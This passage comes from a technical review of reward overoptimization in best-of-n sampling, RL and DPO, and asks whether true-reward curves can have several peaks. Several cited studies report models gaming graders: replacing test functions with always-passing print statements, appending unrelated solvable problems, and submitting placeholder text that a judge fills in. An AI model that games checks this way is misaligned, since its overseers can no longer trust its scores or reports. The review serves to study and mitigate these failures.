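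The wrong programs at the top of the ranking were about 13% longer than other wrong programs. They were also more likely to parse as valid Python, define the requested function and include a description of it, but 13 percentage points less likely to contain examples or tests. These comparisons don't show which features caused the high scores.

Comparing accuracy at eight values of n doesn't assume that the curve has a single peak. But the cap experiment has only 32 responses per prompt, so it can't detect a recovery at n above 32. A rise near the end of the measured range would also be hard to confirm, because the estimate at n = 32 depends on a single response to each prompt.

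### Pools of thousands of responses

Khalaf and colleagues had enough responses to observe peaks at values of n a hundredfold apart. Their base policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and their gold model was AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. They used AlpacaRM's scores to label 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, on which they trained proxies with 44 million parameters. They did 32 training runs, with four random seeds for each setting. Half of the runs used clean labels, and in the other half 25% of the labels were noisy.

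They report three shapes. Some curves rose and then fell, and this was more pronounced with noisy labels and less training data. Others fell from the start. In some of the noisy runs with 20,000 or 80,000 comparisons, true reward fell or stayed flat over small and medium n and then rose suddenly at large n. Khalaf and colleagues call this last shape reward grokking.

These rises may not be real. Khalaf and colleagues describe them from their plots and leave closer investigation to future work. Near n = 12,600, a curve estimated from this pool would depend on one or two responses to each of the 800 prompts, so correlated noise could produce a smooth rise like this at the end of the curve.

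In a separate experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. They set the proxy equal to the true reward except in the top 5% to 20% of responses, where they reversed the order. Q therefore rises to its maximum at the edge of the reversed group and then falls, so V can have only one peak. The experiment tests HedgeTune in a case that meets its assumption.

Aouad and colleagues studied how the peak's height depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They trained each proxy on M comparisons, with M from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest average gold score across a logarithmic grid of n up to 8,192.

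If the gold scores of different responses are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a policy whose divergence from the base policy is KL has an expected gain of at most KL/t + tσ²/2 for every t > 0. The t that minimizes this bound gives a limit of σ√(2 KL). The training data impose a second limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. If a share p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the policy has information about at most 2pM relevant responses on average. Even if it picks the best of them, its expected gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

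The smaller of the two limits applies, so the combined limit rises like √KL as KL grows and then flattens. It limits how high V can get, but not how many peaks it has. Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and base policies for which the best achievable gain is within a constant factor of this limit.

The measured peak closely followed a + b√(log M). For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with clean labels, this form explained 99.2% of the variance across ten training sizes. A straight line in log M explained 99.0%, √M explained 80.3%, and M itself explained 57.1%. The first two forms are hard to tell apart because √(log M) is nearly a straight line in log M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M) did.

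We can learn little from these results about what happens after the peak. Aouad and colleagues plot the full best-of-n curves of the smallest proxy for four training sizes, with clean and noisy labels, but give no numbers for how far the curves flatten or fall. Their pool and grid could have shown two well-separated peaks. A small second peak would have been harder to confirm, because the estimate at n = 8,192 depends on one response to each of 128 prompts. If the gold scores of those responses have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is about 0.09.

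Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers to each problem with six different reward models. As n grew, best-of-n accuracy sometimes kept rising, sometimes levelled off and sometimes fell, while the chance that at least one of the n answers was correct rose quickly. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but for most reward models the scores of incorrect answers varied more. If scores are Gaussian, this combination makes accuracy rise and then fall.

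Their stopping rule, which needs no correctness labels, worked as this explanation predicts. They tested it on the scores of RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, the reward model with which accuracy fell most often, and never let it stop before n = 32. On the problems where accuracy fell at large n, the rule gave higher accuracy than ordinary best-of-n and used far fewer samples. On the problems where accuracy kept rising, it used fewer samples but did not improve accuracy.

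It is not known whether any of these real curves has a second peak. Yano and colleagues estimated accuracy from 1,000 random draws at each n, which adds a standard error of up to 1.6 points to the curve of a single problem. The exact formula for V̂ would remove this error, but V̂(100) for a single problem would still be only about as precise as an average of 199 answers, with a standard error of up to 3.5 points. V̂(1,000) would be about as precise as an average of 19 answers, with a standard error of up to 11 points. A second peak at large n would therefore have to be very high to stand out in a single problem, and smaller ones would show up only in an average over many similar problems.

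## Reinforcement learning: more ways to turn

Unlike best-of-n and exponential tilting, reinforcement learning has no formula for the probability of every response at every strength of optimization. A training run samples responses from the model, scores them with the proxy, changes the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, and repeats this with the updated model. The formula Gao and colleagues fitted to their reinforcement learning runs has a single peak, but no theorem guarantees that a real run will follow it.

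### Why the single-peak theorems do not carry over

Training doesn't have to pass through the tilted policies. Suppose a model stores one adjustable number for each response to each prompt and uses a softmax to turn these numbers into probabilities. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the gradient for this case, in which each number changes in proportion to how often the prompt comes up, how likely the response already is, and how far its reward is above the current average. Under tilting, the factor exp(βr) does not depend on how common the prompt is or how likely the response already is.

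A variant called natural policy gradient removes this dependence. Each update multiplies a response's probability by exp(ηA), where η is the step size and A is the reward minus the current average, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) describes this as mirror ascent under the KL divergence. If each episode is a single choice with fixed rewards, k updates give exactly the tilted policy with β = ηk, so the earlier result for tilting applies to each prompt. A language model can't follow this path exactly because it uses the same weights for every prompt, so learning on one prompt changes its answers to others.

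Karlin's theorem also requires the averaged function to stay fixed. Under tilting, two responses to a prompt with the same proxy reward always keep the same relative probability, so the average true reward at that proxy reward never changes. Training can shift probability from one response to the other. If a model first earns a proxy reward of 0.9 with good answers and later with padded ones, true reward falls although the proxy reward stays the same.

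The responses the policy is likely to sample also change during training, and training can only reinforce responses that are sampled. At 256 samples per step, a behavior with probability 1 in 100,000 takes about 390 steps on average to appear once, unless learning something else makes it more likely first.

Training steps also don't measure optimization strength on a fixed scale. GRPO, for example, samples a group of answers to each prompt and weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If only one of 16 answers succeeds, it gets a weight of about 3.9, but if half succeed, each success gets a weight of 1. If all 16 get the same reward, every weight is zero. A step can therefore change the policy a lot or barely at all.

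### Policies as points in a polytope

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) give a geometric explanation of overoptimization that also covers tasks with many steps. They describe a policy by its visit frequencies, meaning how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting less. The policy's return, or expected total reward, is the sum of each frequency times its reward. The true and proxy returns are therefore both linear functions of the same frequencies.

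With finitely many situations and actions, the possible lists form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Its corners correspond to policies that never randomize. Steepest ascent moves through the polytope in whichever direction raises the proxy return fastest per unit of distance. In the interior, this is the direction of the proxy reward. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90°, true return rises at first.

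When the path reaches a face, some action has become as rare as it can be, and the path must turn and follow the face. The new direction still raises the proxy return but may lower the true return, and the same can happen at every later face. The angle between the two rewards ignores differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, so it is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

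Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy return gained per unit of distance never increases from one segment to the next. This result doesn't constrain the order in which true return rises and falls, and none of their results limits how many times it can fall. They also point out that true return can keep rising after the path hits a face.

Their experiments used small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees, with random pairs of rewards. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, true return ended below its highest value. They write that true return typically either rises throughout or rises and then falls. But their measure of the drop compares only the highest and last values, so it can't show a second peak or a dip followed by a full recovery.

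### Four situations and two peaks

A small example shows that steepest ascent can produce two peaks. Four situations occur with frequencies 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, whatever the policy does. In each one, the policy chooses between actions a and b. Action a always has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 0. Action b always has a proxy reward of 1, but its true reward is +2, −2, +2 and −1 in the four situations, respectively.

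Start from the policy that never chooses b. All four situations offer the same proxy gain per unit of visit frequency, so steepest ascent raises the frequency of b equally in all of them. The rarest situation reaches its limit at 0.1, and the other three continue without it:

| Frequency of b where it is still rising | Situations still changing | Slope of true return | Proxy return at the end | True return at the end |
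|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | All four | 2 − 2 + 2 − 1 = +1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | Last three | −2 + 2 − 1 = −1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | Last two | 2 − 1 = +1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | Last one | −1 | 1.0 | 0 |

True return goes 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0, so it has two peaks and three turning points. The mechanism is the same as for tilting across groups of prompts, with situations in place of groups.

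With more situations, steepest ascent can produce any sequence of rises and falls. The curve follows a chosen list of slopes if the last situation's true reward equals the last slope and every other situation's true reward equals its own slope minus the next one. In such examples, the curve can't turn more times than the true rewards change sign when listed from the rarest situation to the most common.

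Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to follow a path roughly like steepest ascent. But other methods can give very different curves in the same example. Here are three methods that all start by choosing a and b equally often and all approach the policy that always chooses b:

| Method | True return |
|---|---|
| Natural policy gradient, which follows the tilting path | Stays at 0 |
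| Softmax policy gradient | Falls to about −0.025, then climbs back toward 0 |
| Steepest ascent in visit frequencies | 0, 0.05, 0, 0.05, 0 |

Natural policy gradient raises the probability of b equally in every situation, and the frequency-weighted true rewards add up to zero, so the average true reward doesn't change. Softmax policy gradient learns fastest in the most common situation, where b is harmful, so the true reward falls first. Steepest ascent finishes learning in the rarest situation first. The number of peaks therefore depends on the learning algorithm as well as the rewards and the starting point. *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) plots small problems in which ordinary policy gradient likewise moves from one corner to the next instead of taking the shortest path.

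### What cautious stopping saves and gives up

Karwowski and colleagues also propose a stopping rule for cases where the true reward is unknown but lies within an angle θ of the proxy. For each segment of the path, the rule computes the cosine of the angle between the direction of travel and the proxy reward. It stops before the first segment where this cosine is less than sin θ, because no reward within θ of the proxy can have fallen up to that point, but at least one would fall on the next segment.

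The theorem behind the rule is stated for any θ up to 180°, but it holds only up to 90°. Beyond that, sin θ decreases, so the rule becomes less cautious as the uncertainty grows. The published pseudocode also reverses the inequality, so it continues when it should stop, although the inequality is correct in the written statement of the rule.

In the example, the angle between the rewards is 82°, and its sine is 0.99. The cosines of the four segments are 1, 0.87, 0.71 and 0.5, so the rule stops after the first segment, at the first peak. Continuing to the end of the path would lose 0.1 of true return, and the second peak is no higher than the first. But the best policy, which chooses b only in the first and third situations, would earn a true return of 0.8.

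The rule can sacrifice much more true return than this. Suppose the true rewards of b are −2, −1, +2 and +2, from the rarest situation to the most common. The angle is still 82°, so the rule stops at the same place, with a true return of 0.1. Without the rule, true return would climb to 0.4, 0.8 and finally 1.0. We can't distinguish this harmless case from the one with two peaks by the angle alone.

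Underestimating the angle is also risky. If we assumed an angle between 45° and 60° in the original example, the rule would stop after the second segment, at the bottom of the valley.

The stopping point does not always have the best worst-case true return on the path, although Karwowski and colleagues also state that it does. Suppose θ is 50° in the same four situations, and the possible true rewards of b are scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The rule stops after the second segment, where the worst-case return is 0.159, but continuing through the third segment would raise it to 0.162. The third segment lowers the return for some true rewards, but not for the one with the lowest return at the stopping point.

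In the experiments, the early stopping rule prevented every drop, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the angle was small.

### Three causes of repeated turns

A training curve can turn several times because a fixed proxy has several flaws, because the model discovers a new behavior late, or because the proxy itself changes. These causes can occur together, but they leave different traces:

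| Cause | What changes during training | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed proxy with several flaws | The policy moves past one flaw and reaches another | Repeat the run and see whether the turns recur at similar proxy scores |
| Late discovery | A new behavior appears among the samples | Use more samples per step, or teach the behavior in advance, and see whether the turn comes earlier |
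| A changing proxy | The same response gets a different score | Freeze the proxy and see whether the turn disappears |

If a fixed proxy has several flaws, the curve can have a second peak only if the policy reaches better answers between exploiting one flaw and the next, as in the earlier mixture of five groups. Moving straight from one harmful exploit to a worse one only prolongs the decline. An exploit that always earns the highest possible reward may also keep the policy from moving on. With GRPO, once all the answers in every group get that reward, only the KL penalty still changes the policy, so the curve levels off.

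Most measured runs with a fixed proxy show one peak or a plateau. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training in which a judge scores answers against a list of criteria. On difficult medical questions unlike those used in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the proxy score kept rising and reached 72%. On science questions, the gold score peaked at 67.5% and then fell by 22 percentage points within the 600 steps.

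When models began cheating in *Countdown-Code* (2026), true reward plateaued for two of them and dropped for two others. True reward stays the same if cheating replaces only answers that would have been wrong, but falls if it also replaces correct ones.

A plateau can also last. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports coding runs on easier problems, which led to less exploitation. In these runs, doubling the training from 400 to 800 steps made no statistically significant difference to the rate of exploitation or to performance. There could still have been a large second turn between steps 400 and 800 if the curve moved away and then came back.

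### Direct alignment

Direct alignment methods train a model on human preferences without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It solves the tilting formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant for each prompt, where β is now the strength of the KL penalty. It then adjusts the policy π to fit these implied rewards to the recorded preferences. The proxy therefore changes with the policy, so the single-peak theorems, which require a fixed score, do not apply.

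Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They compared DPO with two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of the KL penalty. They estimated true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to one written by a person.

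This win rate generally rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, though the largest model showed little or no decline with IPO. With a weak KL penalty, most runs of the largest model did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The formula from Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments and a quadratic in √KL, both single-peaked, fitted the win rates about equally well. The experiments covered only seven penalty strengths, with four intermediate checkpoints per run, so a narrow second peak could easily have fallen between the measurements.

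Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to preference data that don't fully determine how likely each response should be. Suppose there are three responses, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one vote for the second over the first. If the first two responses start out equally likely, DPO fits the votes perfectly as long as those responses stay equally likely. Nearly all the probability can therefore move to the third response, which appears in no comparison. In a small simulated problem with a single preference, all three methods moved substantial probability to responses outside the data.

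### Late discovery and the return to exploiting

A long rise doesn't show that the model has found all the proxy's flaws. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes math training in which a reward model judged the whole response. With one type of reward model, training went smoothly until step 400 and then collapsed. With two others, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps. The models had learned to attempt the given problem and then add an unrelated one they could solve, which earned full reward.

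*Debate as Reward* (2026) trained a model to propose research ideas. The average reward stayed near zero for six epochs, then rose sharply to almost 1 by epoch 11. The model was submitting placeholder text such as "your answer here". The judge, which had been given the correct abstract, filled in the missing idea itself and gave full marks.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tracks several families of loopholes in fixed judges. It counts a family as exploited once wrong answers of that kind that pass the judge exceed their initial share by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row. In one test, the judge was designed to accept every answer that lacked the required box. Exploitation began only at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers.

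In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) observed models that tried to exploit their grader, gave up, and later tried again. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 points if it passed all the tests. The models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, though no prompt told them to. Training ran for 200 steps, each using 16 answers per problem for 16 problems.

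Both models went through the same three phases with all five random seeds:

| Steps | Main behavior | Honest solving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 10 | Many answers replace the tests, but with new tests that their own code fails | Low |
| About 10 to 25 | The model mostly attempts real solutions | Higher, but still limited |
| From about 25 | The model replaces the tests with print statements that always pass | Falls |

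If we plot honest solving as the true reward, the curve rises and then falls, so it has one peak. The share of attempts to exploit the grader has a valley, because it falls and then rises in a second wave of exploitation. A second peak in true performance would require the models to return to honest solving after step 25.

By the end of training, Phi exploited the grader on 99.9% of test problems when it had the chance. Without access to the tests, it solved 1.2% of problems, compared with 15.2% for the same model trained without access. Llama exploited the grader on 78.9% of problems and solved 1.9% without access, compared with 6.8% for the Llama model trained without access.

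Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to exploiting because honest solutions earned too little reward, so they made the problems easier. With easy and medium problems, Phi kept solving them honestly, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still returned to exploiting.

They then kept the easier problems but capped the number of correct answers that could contribute to each update at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10 out of 256. In both models, lower caps shortened the honest phase and made exploitation return sooner. This is stronger evidence than the change in difficulty, because the problems stayed the same. For Phi, the cap determined whether honest solving kept its gains or collapsed, even though the grader had the same flaw throughout.

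### How the training recipe moves the turn

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied the timing of exploitation on a much larger scale in *SimHack*, using 325 runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode problems. In most runs, the model could supply its own tests, as in Wu and Tang's experiment. In the others, it could earn full reward by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the prompt. The onset is the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit the flaw.

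A higher rate of exploitation before training didn't always lead to an earlier onset. For the same starting model, the onset also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem. More answers could bring it forward, as we would expect if the model must first find the exploit by chance. Putting easy problems first led to an earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few correct answers compete with the exploit.

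They also built a simulator that tracks the probabilities of correct, exploiting and other answers to each problem. They fitted it to ten runs of the small model, then used it to predict the larger model's median onset under eight recipes. The average error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% when they estimated the onset from five real runs of each recipe. They then used the simulator to choose four problem orders, which delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% relative to four standard orders.

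Because the onset varies between runs, averaging over runs can create new peaks, just as averaging over prompts can. Suppose that in each of two runs, true reward rises from zero by one point every 10 steps until the policy finds an exploit, then drops back to zero. This happens at step 100 in one run and step 200 in the other. Each run has a single peak, but their average rises to 10 at step 100, drops to 5, and climbs to a second peak of 10 at step 200 before dropping to zero.

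### When the proxy changes

Changing the reward during training can make a curve turn at almost any time. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), about 40% of a model's answers exploited the proxy by around step 180. When the experimenters switched to the gold reward, exploitation fell within 20 steps. In one branch, they restored the original proxy after 80 steps and exploitation quickly returned, so the curve turned twice. Although the gold reward suppressed exploitation, tests showed no measurable decline in the model's ability to reason about the exploits.

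Repairing individual flaws also changes the proxy. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes training a model in simulated systems of rules and adding new rules to close the loopholes it found. Over 100 rounds, the best scores came early in most environments, but the number of loopholes kept growing. Some later exploits used the old mechanism while complying with the wording of a new rule. The loophole counts don't show how often true performance recovers between exploits.

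Developers often retrain the reward model on purpose. In iterated RLHF, they collect new preferences on the latest model's responses, train a new proxy reward model and optimize the model again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxies had 70 or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters replaced human judges. In each round, they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions and trained the policy for 6,000 steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They ran most settings with eight random seeds.

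Each round has its own proxy and therefore its own true-reward curve. Four single-peaked curves joined end to end could have four peaks over 24,000 steps, and some of the drops might only reflect a restart. Wolf and colleagues' most reliable method starts every round from the original fine-tuned model, which discards the previous round's gains along with its damage.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. When Wolf and colleagues restarted from the original model each round and trained the proxy on the preferences from all rounds, the gold score in the fourth round stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

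Each point on these curves is the average gold score of a group of checkpoints with similar KL divergence, pooled from all seeds. Different seeds can contribute to different parts of a curve, so a change in the mix of seeds could create or hide a turn. The curves for individual seeds are a better guide to the number of peaks.

A better proxy doesn't guarantee a second peak. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead of restarting, the model overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. They attribute this to the policy's loss of variety after long optimization, which left few different responses to select from using the new proxy. Starting each round from a mixture of the previous round's starting and final weights improved results steadily on average, but the seeds that had overoptimized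 most severely didn't recover.
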